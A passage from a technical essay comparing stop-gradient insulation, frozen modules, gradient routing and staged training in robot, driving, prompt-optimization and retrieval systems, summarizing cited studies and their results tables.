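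In the most relevant test, the developers trained a real robot arm separately to plug in a network cable and to apply waterproofing, then had it do both in a row. They report that it succeeded and that modular systems did worse, but they give no success rates. They also don't compare their system with the same parts trained separately on the same data, which they would need to do to support their claim. Other researchers have run controlled comparisons on robots and driving systems, which the next section covers.

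*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments with language models on artificial text puzzles. Each puzzle combines simple operations on strings with rules about which earlier result to use next. Models trained on combinations handled new combinations better than models trained on each operation alone. When an operation was withheld from reinforcement learning, the models had to be trained on it as part of a combination to repair the gap, because training on it alone did not work.

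This is good evidence for training on whole tasks, but weaker evidence against protecting interfaces. Kong and colleagues trained a single model, which had no boundary between modules, and they started by giving it worked examples that included the intermediate steps. Developers of a composite system can also train a downstream module on real messages from the upstream module while blocking the gradient to the upstream module.

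### When protection should be cheap

Protecting an interface does little harm to performance if the interface is sufficient, meaning that the best downstream module could do as well from correct messages as from the raw input. Developers can estimate this by training a flexible downstream module on correct messages, once with the raw input added and once without it. If the module performs much better with the raw input, the interface leaves out something useful. A small difference is less conclusive, because the module may have failed to learn from the extra input.

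The upstream module also needs good labels and enough capacity to learn from them. If its errors are small, joint training gains little by moving them. Labels matter most where the downstream module is sensitive to mistakes, such as when a cup is within the arm's reach, and an average accuracy score can hide a shortage of labels for those cases.

Finally, the downstream module must be able to adapt to correct messages, as b could in the two-weight system whenever it was trained. Wu and colleagues show that retraining the module is not always enough. In one of their examples, more accurate messages form a curved pattern that a linear downstream classifier can't separate, so its performance falls even after retraining. In another, the classifier is flexible enough, but six training examples are too few for it to find the more complicated boundary that the more accurate messages require.

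## What does a stop-gradient boundary protect, and what does it cost?

A stop-gradient boundary lets a downstream module learn from an upstream module without changing it. Developers apply an operator, sg, to the message z between the two. The operator leaves z unchanged when the system runs forward, so sg(z) = z. When the training software computes gradients, it treats sg(z) as a constant, so the operator's derivative is zero.

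Earlier, the chain rule gave the gradient of the loss L for an upstream module with weights u, which passes a message z to a downstream module with output y. The operator adds a factor of zero to that gradient:

∂L/∂u = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂sg(z) · 0 · ∂z/∂u = 0

A stop-gradient leaves the downstream module's update unchanged but gives the upstream module no update. In the earlier two-weight system, this kept the message correct with no downside, but only because the upstream module already worked correctly. A module that still has to learn needs another training signal.

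### Where the boundary sits in a robot model

Most of the evidence on stop-gradients in composite systems comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers start with a vision-language model trained on web text and images, then attach a smaller network, the action module, which outputs continuous commands such as joint angles. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) call one version of this design the current default in frontier systems.

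The action module usually starts with random weights, so coupled training's first updates to the vision-language model are largely arbitrary and may erase some of what it learned from the web. A typical symptom is that the robot ignores its instructions. For example, Physical Intelligence's model π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of trash instead.

*Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) traces several remedies that Physical Intelligence tried. The successor model π0-FAST had no action module, and π0.5, another successor, added one only after the vision-language model had learned about movements. The company's researchers then put a stop-gradient between the two modules, as described in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025).

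The two modules are connected by attention. At each layer, the vision-language model turns every piece of its input, such as a word or a patch of an image, into two vectors called a key and a value. The action module produces a query q, compares it with the keys k₁ to kₙ, and takes a weighted average of the values v₁ to vₙ. Leaving out the action module's attention to its own vectors, the calculation is

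w = softmax(q · sg(k₁), …, q · sg(kₙ))

result = w₁ · sg(v₁) + … + wₙ · sg(vₙ)

The softmax function turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. Since there is no stop-gradient on the query, the action module can learn which queries to use, but it can't change the keys and values. The vision-language model receives no input from the action module. It also uses the keys and values in its own processing, where gradients flow normally, so its own losses can still train it.

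### Why the vision-language model needs its own signal

A model that has learned to caption pictures may not represent the exact distance between a gripper and a handle. In coupled training, the action module's loss can teach it to, but a stop-gradient boundary blocks the gradients from that loss, so the model needs another training signal. Driess and colleagues consider the boundary sensible only if the vision-language model also learns to predict actions directly. They report that a robot whose vision-language model stayed frozen scored 0%.

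Their substitute signal consists of action tokens. A method called FAST compresses a recorded movement, rounds the result and encodes it as a short sequence of symbols. The vision-language model learns to predict these symbols as it would predict words. The full training loss has three parts:

L = L_text + L_tokens + L_flow

The first two terms train the vision-language model on text and action tokens. The third trains only the action module, using flow matching. Developers mix a recorded movement with random noise, and the module learns the direction that leads from the noise to the movement. When the robot is operating, the module starts from pure noise and follows the directions it has learned for a few steps.

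The action tokens are useful only during training. Generating them one at a time takes π0-FAST about 750 milliseconds for each second of movement, which is too slow for smooth control. Driess and colleagues also prevent the action module from reading the tokens, because they encode the actions it is supposed to produce.

### What the first experiments found

Driess and colleagues tested the method mainly on real robots, with ten attempts per task for each system. In one task, a robot arm had to open a kitchen drawer, put objects into it and close it, in a room that did not appear in the training data. In another, it had to clear 12 objects from a table and put each one in the right container. They compared the method with several others, including three that help to isolate its effects:

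- π0 has an action module but no stop-gradient, action tokens or general vision-language data.
- π0-FAST has action tokens but no action module.
- A third system uses the full method without the stop-gradient.

The full method performed best in the real-robot tests, but the benefit of the stop-gradient varied by task. Without it, the robot had trouble following instructions in the drawer task. The robot still cleared the table well when the training data came from one type of robot, but completed less of that task when the data came from many types. Training the vision-language model on general image and text data as well provided some of the same protection, since removing the stop-gradient then did less harm to instruction following.

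The benefit was less clear on public benchmarks. On DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks, the full method scored 0.55, compared with 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST (each ±0.09). In the LIBERO simulations, it scored a record 96.0% on a set of 90 tasks, but on a set of longer tasks it scored 85.8%, compared with 94.5% for a competing system.

Training was also much faster. On the table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance. *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) credits this speedup to insulation, but π0 also lacked action tokens. π0-FAST, which has the tokens but no boundary, learned as quickly as the full method, so the tokens are the more likely explanation. Training on both kinds of output adds about 20% to the computation per step, but the faster learning more than offsets this.

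### Separating the boundary from the action tokens

Driess and colleagues never tested insulation without action tokens, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributes. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* They trained a driving model four ways, with insulated or coupled gradients and with or without a loss on action tokens. Every version used the same architecture, and within each training schedule, each insulated version used the same data as its coupled counterpart.

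The driving model looks at camera images and writes a short rationale, such as a description of a nearby road user and the planned response. The action module then reads the keys and values and predicts 64 pairs of acceleration and steering curvature for the next 6.4 seconds. To remove the action-token signal, Hancock and colleagues switched off the loss on those tokens but kept the weights of the other text losses the same. The action module could not read the future tokens in any version.

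They repeated the comparison under three schedules of 300,000 steps each. In concurrent training, both modules learned from the start. In the other two, one module trained alone for 100,000 steps before joint training began. One of these schedules trained the action module first while the vision-language model stayed frozen. The other trained the vision-language model first, before the action module existed.

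#### Predicting a recorded drive

The open-loop test compares the model's predicted path with the path a real car took. The score is the average distance between the two, so lower is better. Hancock and colleagues used 1,434 ordinary examples and 273 examples from unusual situations.

With action tokens, insulated and coupled training gave similar results. Under concurrent training, insulation was slightly better on ordinary examples. Without action tokens, coupling reduced the error by about 26% on ordinary examples and 24% on unusual ones. Coupling also helped under the other two schedules.

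It is plausible that the vision-language model needs some signal about future movement, and that either action tokens or the gradient from the action module can provide much of it. But they affect the interface differently, because the gradient depends on the action module's current faults, while action tokens come from recorded drives.

#### Driving in a simulator

In a closed-loop test, the model controls the car, so each error changes the model's next input. Hancock and colleagues ran every version five times in each of 827 simulated scenes. The table gives average route progress and the share of runs in which the car left the road or caused a collision.

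| Schedule | Action tokens | Progress, insulated | Progress, coupled | Failures, insulated | Failures, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | Yes | 0.600 | 0.703 | 24.8% | 22.6% |
| Concurrent | No | 0.425 | 0.601 | 49.1% | 31.1% |
| Vision-language model first | Yes | 0.648 | 0.646 | 20.3% | 28.2% |
| Vision-language model first | No | 0.555 | 0.587 | 35.5% | 30.5% |
| Action module first | Yes | 0.597 | 0.625 | 22.0% | 23.1% |
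| Action module first | No | 0.538 | 0.604 | 42.9% | 32.1% |

Under concurrent training, coupling raised progress by 17% with action tokens and by 41% without them. The open-loop test had shown almost no difference between insulation and coupling when action tokens were present, so that test alone would have missed a substantial loss of progress from insulation. Coupling without tokens made about as much progress as insulation with tokens (0.601 and 0.600).

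When the vision-language model trained first on action tokens, the car made almost the same progress with insulation (0.648) as with coupling (0.646). The insulated car also failed less often, and its failure rate of 20.3% was the lowest of all twelve versions. This training order is close to the one used for π0.5, so the results give some support to that method, even though Hancock and colleagues argue against insulation as a default. Concurrent coupled training with tokens produced the most progress, with a failure rate of 22.6%.

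Comparisons between training schedules are less reliable than comparisons within a single schedule. The action module received about 97,000 updates when the vision-language model was trained first, 145,500 when the two were trained concurrently, and 197,000 when the action module was trained first. Without action tokens, the vision-language model also had no driving data to train on during its head start.

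#### Written rationales

Hancock and colleagues used a separate classifier to compare each of the vision-language model's driving rationales with a reference. Under concurrent training with action tokens, the insulated and coupled models' rationales passed at nearly the same rate on ordinary examples, 64.7% and 64.9% respectively. If coupling had damaged the model's grasp of language, one might expect the coupled model's rate to be lower.

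Insulation had no consistent advantage. Without action tokens, coupling appeared to improve the rationales (a 63.5% pass rate, versus 56.6% for insulation). Under the two staged schedules, the insulated models did slightly better. In unusual situations, the largest gap favored insulation (45.8% versus 38.8%, with action tokens and the action module trained first), but the confidence intervals overlapped.

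These scores measure whether a rationale resembles the reference, not whether it explains the car's movement. The action module reads keys and values, which can carry information that the rationale leaves out. A good score therefore doesn't show that an auditor could rely on the text.

#### Moving objects in a simulated kitchen

Hancock and colleagues repeated the concurrent experiment with their own version of π0.5 and another robot model, MolmoAct2. The robots had to stack blocks, put food in a bowl and place a sponge on a frying pan. Each version made 50 attempts at each task and received partial credit. In the sponge task, for instance, bringing the gripper within 20 centimetres of the sponge earned a third of the credit.

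| Training | π0.5 version | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated, with action tokens | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Coupled, with action tokens | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Insulated, without action tokens | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Coupled, without action tokens | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Coupling helped in all four comparisons, though by only 2.3 points for MolmoAct2 with action tokens. Both models did best with coupling and without action tokens. The tokens helped the insulated versions but seem to have made the coupled ones worse, especially for MolmoAct2.

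The public release of MolmoAct2, which had learned to predict action tokens before receiving an action module, scored 32.9% after some further training on the test robot, well above the 22.0% of the insulated version trained concurrently. MolmoAct2's developers had used insulation during general training, and Hancock and colleagues turned it off for the final adaptation. A published π0.5 model trained with insulation reached 40.0% under a different test procedure, but it had learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot data, while Hancock and colleagues' version learned mainly from a 350-hour dataset.

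The study's main weakness is that each version was trained only once. A driving run took about 15,000 GPU-hours on average, so repeating them all would have taken a lot of compute. The reported confidence intervals for driving account for the choice of test examples but not for variation between training runs. All the closed-loop tests were in simulation. The experiments also don't show why coupling helped.

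### Where other studies agree and conflict

*Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the robotics developer X Square Robot, also favors coupling. Its model trains on action tokens, general image and text data, and continuous movements, with no stop-gradient. After the early stage of training, the loss on continuous movements accounts for only about 5% of the updates to the vision-language model, but the developers still report that blocking this gradient made the robot perform substantially worse.

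They also report that the model kept its general vision-language abilities and improved by 21.8% at locating and understanding things relevant to a robot. So coupling doesn't have to destroy what a model learned from the web, at least if the model keeps training on similar data. On 15 real-robot tasks, the model outperformed π0.5 by 17.5 percentage points. The two systems also differ in their data, action tokens and loss for continuous movements, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of coupling.

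Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that the harm comes from an untrained action module rather than from coupling itself. A robot recording may contain hundreds of images but only one instruction, so the module can learn to predict movements from the images alone. Its gradient then trains the vision-language model to neglect the instruction too.

Their remedy is to train the action module on images and movements first, with the instructions hidden and the vision-language model frozen. They then add the instructions and train further. The table shows success rates on a simulated task of picking up an object and putting it in a container.

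| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Insulated | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Action module first, then insulated | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Action module first, then coupled | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

Preparing the action module raised average success across the four columns by more than 20 points under either kind of training, while the choice between insulation and coupling changed it by at most 4 points. However, the insulated versions in this table kept the vision-language model frozen, so they lacked the action-token signal that Driess and colleagues consider necessary.

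Xu and colleagues also found that a robot may not use the knowledge it retains. When the instruction named a different object from the one in training, π0.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time, despite its insulated training. When the objects merely changed places, its success rate ranged from 8% to 38%.

Hancock and colleagues' driving results only partly fit this explanation. Preparing the action module first did not make coupling more helpful. Coupling helped most under concurrent training, when the action module started with random weights and should have done the most harm. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues tested unfamiliar instructions, while the driving tests did not focus on instructions.

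The best controlled evidence for insulation on real robots comes from Choghari and colleagues, who trained a two-armed robot with and without insulation, using action tokens in every version. They also varied whether the robot learned to predict its next subtask, such as picking up a plate. Each version made 150 attempts across six tasks.

Insulation raised the success rate from 24.7% to 28.0% with subtask training and from 17.3% to 26.0% without it. The average gain is 6 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it could be partly due to chance. The robot started from a released π0.5 model whose action module had already been trained, so if the gain is real, an untrained action module can't be the only reason to insulate.

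The evidence suggests that the performance drop from a stop-gradient boundary varies. It is large when the boundary removes the upstream module's only signal about the downstream task, and can be close to zero when that module has already learned from a good substitute for that signal. Two of the six insulated or frozen systems that Hancock and colleagues list, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, use no action tokens. This may reduce their performance, though nobody has shown this by training the same systems with and without action tokens.

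### Retained knowledge is not a narrow role

A stop-gradient controls only where the training signal goes. Whether the message is correct depends on the upstream module's other losses.

In the cup-finding robot described earlier, those losses could come from measured cup positions, which would give the message a meaning that someone could check. The vision-language models in these studies learn from captions, questions, rationales and movements, and none of the losses on these data specifies what a particular key or value should mean.

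The interface is also very large. The vision-language model in Driess and colleagues' system has 18 layers, and for each word or image patch, every layer produces a key and a value of 256 numbers each. The action module can therefore read 9,216 numbers per word or patch. Protecting these numbers from the action module's gradient doesn't make them easier for a person to interpret.

Researchers usually have to test such an interface indirectly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines two robot models whose action modules receive the scene and instruction only through the vision-language model's internal vectors. It varies the wording of the instruction and measures how the robot's movements change. This can reveal that a robot is ignoring part of an instruction, but it doesn't give an auditor a readable message to compare with the scene.

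Action tokens also broaden the upstream module's role. If the vision-language model's stated job is to describe the scene and interpret the instruction, predicting steering or joint movements falls outside it. The action module may then only need to convert a movement that the vision-language model has already predicted. The signal that makes insulation practical therefore also tends to shift the action module's work upstream.

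These studies report success, language following, prediction error and the quality of rationales, but none measures that overlap, module faithfulness or leakage. A system could do well on all their tests while its vision-language model did most of the planning for the action module. Even with a stop-gradient, the whole robot's performance can still influence the upstream module, because developers may use it to choose which version of that module to keep.

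### Gradient routing

A stop-gradient can also separate functions inside a single network. With the method in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), developers choose which parts of the network each training example can update, so that they can place a capability in a known location. Hancock and colleagues use the term "gradient routing" differently, for the choice between coupled and insulated training.

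Let h be the list of values in one layer, and let m be a mask of the same length, with a 1 for each value that may carry a gradient and a 0 for each value that may not. The layer passes on

h′ = m · h + (1 − m) · sg(h)

where the multiplication is done separately for each value. The two terms always add up to h, so the mask doesn't change the network's output. It only removes the gradient wherever m is 0. For example, if a layer has the values 3 and 5, the incoming gradient is (0.4, −0.2) and the mask is (1, 0), the next layer still receives 3 and 5, but the gradient that continues backward is (0.4, 0).

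The gradient mask can depend on the training example. A developer might send gradients from texts about dangerous viruses only to a reserved group of units, and gradients from other texts to the rest of the network. If the knowledge of these viruses ends up in the reserved units, the developer can delete those units after training and test whether the network has lost it.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits. They routed digits 0 to 4 to one half of the compressed code and 5 to 9 to the other half. A new decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4. They also applied the method to removing capabilities from language models and to reinforcement learning with limited supervision.

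The digit experiment tests narrowness more directly than the robot studies do, because it checks whether one part of a network lacks information that belongs elsewhere. The mask alone doesn't guarantee this separation, since units outside the reserved group may learn the same capability from related examples that the developer failed to label. Cloud and colleagues found that routing some of the relevant examples could also bring what the network learned from similar, unlabelled ones into the reserved group, but the results were sensitive to the choice of data, location and mask.

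In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant for language-model pretraining that applies the mask to weights. When some texts were mislabeled, this variant achieved a better balance between removing unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest than filtering the unwanted texts out of the training data did.

In a composite system, the method could in principle keep two jobs separate even when the modules share weights. It would still need each example labeled by job, and it would not make the messages between those jobs readable. Deleting a group of units can show that a capability depends on them, but an auditor still needs an interface with a declared meaning to learn what information one module sent another.

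## What do frozen components and staged training preserve?

Freezing a module blocks every update to its weights, whereas a stop-gradient boundary blocks only the updates that come from downstream. If developers freeze the upstream module, its messages keep their meaning. If they freeze the downstream module, it keeps computing the same function, but the upstream module can still learn to send messages that no longer mean what they should.

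### Freezing one side of an interface

A frozen upstream module g turns the same input x into the same message, z = g(x), however long the downstream module trains. Freezing doesn't ensure that messages stay accurate when the inputs change. For example, a vision module trained in a daylit kitchen may report the wrong positions for cups at night. Freezing also doesn't limit what information the downstream module uses from the message, so it doesn't prevent leakage.

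Freezing a downstream module f stops updates to its weights, but the training signal still passes through them and changes the upstream module. The upstream module's update follows the same formula as in joint training. This is why freezing b in the two-weight system doubled the message from 1 to 2. Reinforcement learning changes text messages in the same way, because the reward depends on what the frozen module does with them.

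### Messages optimized against a frozen language model

A prompt is a message to a model whose weights don't change, so research on prompts shows how far such messages can drift. Some developers use continuous prompts, which are lists of vectors that they place before the input and adjust by gradient descent. Every word in a model's vocabulary also has a vector, so one way to read a continuous prompt is to replace each of its vectors with the word whose vector is closest.

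Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether this reading reveals what a prompt does. They used a frozen GPT-2 model with 774 million weights and five text-classification datasets. For each dataset they picked 62 irrelevant texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences, and trained prompts p to minimize

ℓ(p) + γ · dist(p, t)

where ℓ is the loss on the classification task, dist is the squared distance to the vectors of the irrelevant text t, and γ is 0.01. The second term is a penalty like the λ(z − 1)² of the two-weight system, except that it pulls the message toward a false description.

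Training the prompts to read as irrelevant text barely reduced accuracy. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the words read off the prompt matched the irrelevant text almost perfectly (an overlap F1 of 98). The largest drop across the five datasets was two points, from 88.0% to 86.0%, with an overlap F1 of 86. One prompt that read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy. Prompts trained to match a true description of the task did no better than those trained to match a false one.

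Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons why a continuous prompt can work even when its closest words are misleading. Infinitely many vectors share the same closest word, so a vector can move without changing the word it is read as, and a deep network can turn these small movements into large changes in its output. Accuracy fell less in larger models, by 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest. The experiment shows that misleading prompts exist and are easy to find deliberately. Ordinary training of continuous prompts usually produces readings that look irrelevant, which would at least give a reader reason to distrust them.

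Restricting prompts to real text rules out hidden adjustments between words, but the text may still not make sense. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens (words or pieces of words) for a frozen model. With 16 training examples per class, their five-token prompts gave the model RoBERTa-large an average accuracy of 75.8% on seven classification datasets, compared with 68.6% for handwritten prompts and 69.5% for fine-tuning the model itself.

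Many of the best prompts were gibberish. One that made GPT-2 change the sentiment of a sentence was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When the researchers allowed only fluent prompts, the prompts' perplexity, which is higher for text a language model rates as less probable, fell from about 254,000 to 82. But the score for keeping the sentence's content also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4. Deng and colleagues found that gibberish prompts often worked on other models too, particularly when moved from a smaller model to a larger one, so they can't depend entirely on the quirks of one frozen model.

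### Tests on newer models

These early findings come from models that are very small by current standards. More recent work suggests the problem persists, though nobody seems to have tested it on the largest current models. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that cutting clear examples in a prompt down to apparent gibberish can improve performance on various tasks, and that on several of them the shortened prompt matches or beats the best automatic methods for writing prompts.

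In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts with no apparent connection to the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates built around a tone, a ritual or a persona, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. The search kept the five that gave the frozen target model the highest accuracy, produced 24 variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks of mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning. PromptWizard automatically optimizes prompts that do describe the task.

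| Frozen model | Best of seven standard prompts | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The standard prompts are at a disadvantage because nobody tuned them to each benchmark. PromptWizard is the fairer comparison, and the unrelated prompts beat it on three of the four models.

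Gibberish prompts worked about as well as readable but unrelated prompts on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish and 54.4% with the unrelated prompts. The gibberish prompts still contained a little English that specified the answer format, so part of the gain may come from answers that are easier to score.

Gibberish was much worse at producing one specific behavior. A readable prompt on the theme of being first made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A on 99.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% for a plain instruction to do so and 56.7% for gibberish. Unrelated prompts have limits too. They got the same model to answer with a prime number 15.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a direct instruction.

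Batorski and colleagues also found that their prompts, unlike those of Deng and colleagues, transferred poorly between models. With one prompt for school mathematics problems, OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% but Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 37.8%. The smaller model scored 53.2% with its own prompt. Swapping the frozen module for another model that does the same job is therefore a useful check on whether messages work through their stated content. If performance collapses, they probably depended on something else. If performance holds up, that is weaker evidence that they relied on their stated content, because some gibberish also transfers.

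An auditor who can see inside the frozen model can also check its activations for signs of a machine-optimized prompt. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that such prompts consist mostly of punctuation and rarer nouns, and that a small subset of the model's internal activations clearly separates them from natural text. A detector based on these activations might miss a prompt that is fluent but irrelevant.

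Developers of composite systems usually start from an upstream module that already writes good English. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), a small language model writes advice for each input to a larger, fixed model, and reinforcement learning updates the advisor according to the larger model's output. The advisor in *RLPE* (2026) instead reads a batch of the fixed model's questions, answers and scores, then writes a new prompt to correct that model's mistakes. Messages written this way are much more likely to stay readable than those found by searching over arbitrary tokens. But the score in both systems depends on the final answer, so false advice that improves the answer would score as well as true advice.

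### Four staged recipes

Staged training decides when each module learns as well as whether it learns. For an upstream module g and a downstream module f, developers use four main recipes:

- Train separately, then compose. Developers train g on inputs with labelled messages and f on correct messages, then connect the two without further training.
- Train upstream first. They train g on labelled messages, freeze it, run it on new inputs, and train f on the messages that g actually produces. Some models that predict through named concepts learn in this order.
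- Alternate. They freeze g and train f on the final result, then freeze f and train g on it, and repeat.
- Warm up, then train jointly. They train each module on its own job and then update both on the final result.

The outcome signal never reaches g in the first two recipes, so the messages stay as accurate as training on the labels made them. The signal does reach g in the other two, and how much the messages change depends on the details.

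In alternating training of the two-weight system, the module that trains first makes the whole correction if its turn lasts until the loss is zero. Both a and b start at 1, and the target is 2. If b trains first, it ends at 2 and leaves no error for a to correct, so the message stays at 1. If a trains first, the message goes to 2 and b never moves. In a real system the loss doesn't reach zero, so the upstream module changes a little in each of its turns. When each turn is a single step, alternating training is nearly the same as joint training.

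A warm-up starts the modules in their correct roles but does not keep them there. Suppose separate training has reached a = 1 and b = 2, and the target then changes from 2 to 2.4. If a is frozen, b rises to 2.4 and the message stays correct. Under joint training with very small steps, b² − a² stays at 3 while the product rises to 2.4, which gives a = 1.15 and b = 2.08. The message changes almost twice as much as b because a's gradient is multiplied by b, the larger weight. The driving and robot studies in the previous section used schedules of this kind to improve performance, not to keep messages accurate.

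### Clean inputs in training, errors in use

Unlike the other recipes, composing separately trained modules leaves the downstream module trained only on correct messages, although in use it receives another module's mistakes. For example, a reader that always had the right document in training may never have learned to ignore a wrong one.

A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Let the true distance t vary with a variance of 1, and let the correct motor command be 2t. The upstream module reports z = t + e, where e is an unrelated error with mean zero and variance 0.25. A downstream module that learned from correct distances multiplies the message by 2, so its command is off by 2e, and its average squared error is 4 × 0.25 = 1. If the module learns from real messages instead, the best multiplier is

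b = 2 · 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6

and the average squared error is 0.4² · 1 + 1.6² · 0.25 = 0.8. The downstream module has learned to discount an unreliable message, which lowers the error by 20% without any change to the upstream module.

Training the upstream module first provides this benefit only if the messages used to train the downstream module contain realistic errors. A module usually makes fewer mistakes on its training examples than on new ones, so developers should generate these messages from inputs the upstream module has not seen. They also have to retrain the downstream module whenever they replace the upstream one. Even retraining may not be enough, as Wu and colleagues showed in their work on self-defeating improvements.

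Separate training works best where outside facts fix the meaning of the interface. *Dirac-Interconnected Neural Elements* (Li, Khosrovian and colleagues, 2026) models physical systems such as circuits and springs as learned components that exchange pairs of quantities, for instance a voltage and a current, whose product is power. The method learns the components and their connections together, but developers can later separate the learned subsystems and join them into new systems without retraining. Voltage has the same meaning in every component, but no comparable law fixes the meaning of the vectors and sentences that language models exchange.

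### Independent, joint and two-phase training of a retriever and a generator

*A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these recipes on question answering. The retriever is an embedding model that turns a question into a vector and returns the five Wikipedia passages, out of 29.9 million, with the most similar vectors. A language model, the generator, then writes the answer. The researchers paired two retrievers (MiniLM and MPNet, with 23 million and 109 million weights) with two generators (LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B) and trained all four combinations on the HotPotQA and PopQA datasets.

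In independent training, the retriever learned from labels marking relevant passages. The generator learned to answer from passages the untrained retriever had found, so its training included imperfect ones. Two-phase training used no passage labels. It trained the generator with the retriever frozen, then the retriever with the generator frozen.

Joint training needs a way to send the outcome signal through the choice of passages. One of the two methods in the comparison, RAG-Sequence, treats the choice as a matter of probability:

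P(answer) = Σ P(passage) · P(answer given passage)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages. Suppose the retriever gives two passages equal probability, and the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 with the first passage and 0.2 with the second. The sum is then 0.4, and training raises the retriever's score for the first passage and lowers it for the second. This in effect rewards the retriever for passages that help this particular generator. The other method, RAG-Token, uses a different approximation for the same purpose.

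The table gives averages over the four pairs. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference, and recall measures how often the labelled passages are among the five the retriever returns.

| Training | HotPotQA exact match | HotPotQA recall | HotPotQA hours | PopQA exact match | PopQA recall | PopQA hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 19.1 | 0 | 12.6 | 17.4 | 0 |
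| Retriever only, with labels | 11.1 | 21.4 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 30.8 | 0.4 |
| Generator only | 28.4 | 19.1 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 17.4 | 2.9 |
| Independent | 29.3 | 21.4 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 30.8 | 3.2 |
| Two-phase | 30.0 | 25.1 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 33.3 | 9.4 |
| Joint, RAG-Sequence | 29.1 | 24.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 32.8 | 7.9 |
| Joint, RAG-Token | 29.5 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 8.0 |

The strategies that trained both modules all scored within a point of one another on answer quality for each dataset. Keeping the outcome signal away from the retriever therefore had almost no effect on answer quality here. Independent training was also the fastest, taking a little over half as long as joint training on HotPotQA. Lawton and colleagues recommend it whenever passage labels exist.

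In the row for the generator alone, recall is unchanged at 19.1 and 17.4, because freezing the retriever preserves its weaknesses as well as its role. Exact match was about one point lower than with independent training on HotPotQA, and 8.5 points lower on PopQA, where the retriever had much more to learn.

Recall is also a rough measure of the retriever's faithfulness, and training on the final answer raised it more than training on the labels did. Recall was highest after two-phase training, in which the retriever learned against a frozen generator, the same arrangement that produced gibberish prompts. The retriever probably stayed faithful because it chooses among existing passages, whose vectors also stayed fixed, instead of writing its own messages, so it can't develop a private code. The label-trained retriever may also have been weaker than necessary, since Lawton and colleagues trained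 it in batches of only eight examples and suggest that larger batches might help.

The hours in the table don't include the search for good learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Lawton and colleagues considered nine rates. Trying every rate for each module separately takes 18 runs, while trying every combination takes 81. They skipped the joint search and reused the rates from two-phase training, which might have put joint training at a slight disadvantage. They recommend two-phase training when developers have neither passage labels nor known learning rates, and joint training when developers know the learning rates but lack the labels.

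### Training a searcher for a frozen generator

A more elaborate retriever can search several times before returning its results. *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to do this. The model starts from the passages that the original question retrieves, then writes new queries, selects useful passages from each set of results, and decides when to stop. A frozen generator answers from the selected passages.

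The searcher's reward is the gain over ordinary retrieval:

reward = accuracy with the searcher's passages − accuracy with the top passages for the original question

Jiang and colleagues trained only on questions that the generator got wrong with ordinary retrieval. The second term is then always zero, so the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer or if a language model judges that it does.

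The s3 paper reports that s3 needed only 2,400 training examples, while Search-R1, which trains one model both to search and to answer, used 170,000. The researchers drew these 2,400 examples from about 70,000 hard questions, which they had selected by running the generator on a set of roughly 170,000. Training itself took 114 minutes, compared with 3,780 for Search-R1.

The table shows average accuracy on six general question-answering datasets with three frozen generators. To compare search alone, the researchers also gave each generator the passages that Search-R1 found.

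| Frozen generator | Ordinary retrieval | Search-R1's passages | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5% | 54.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.6% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

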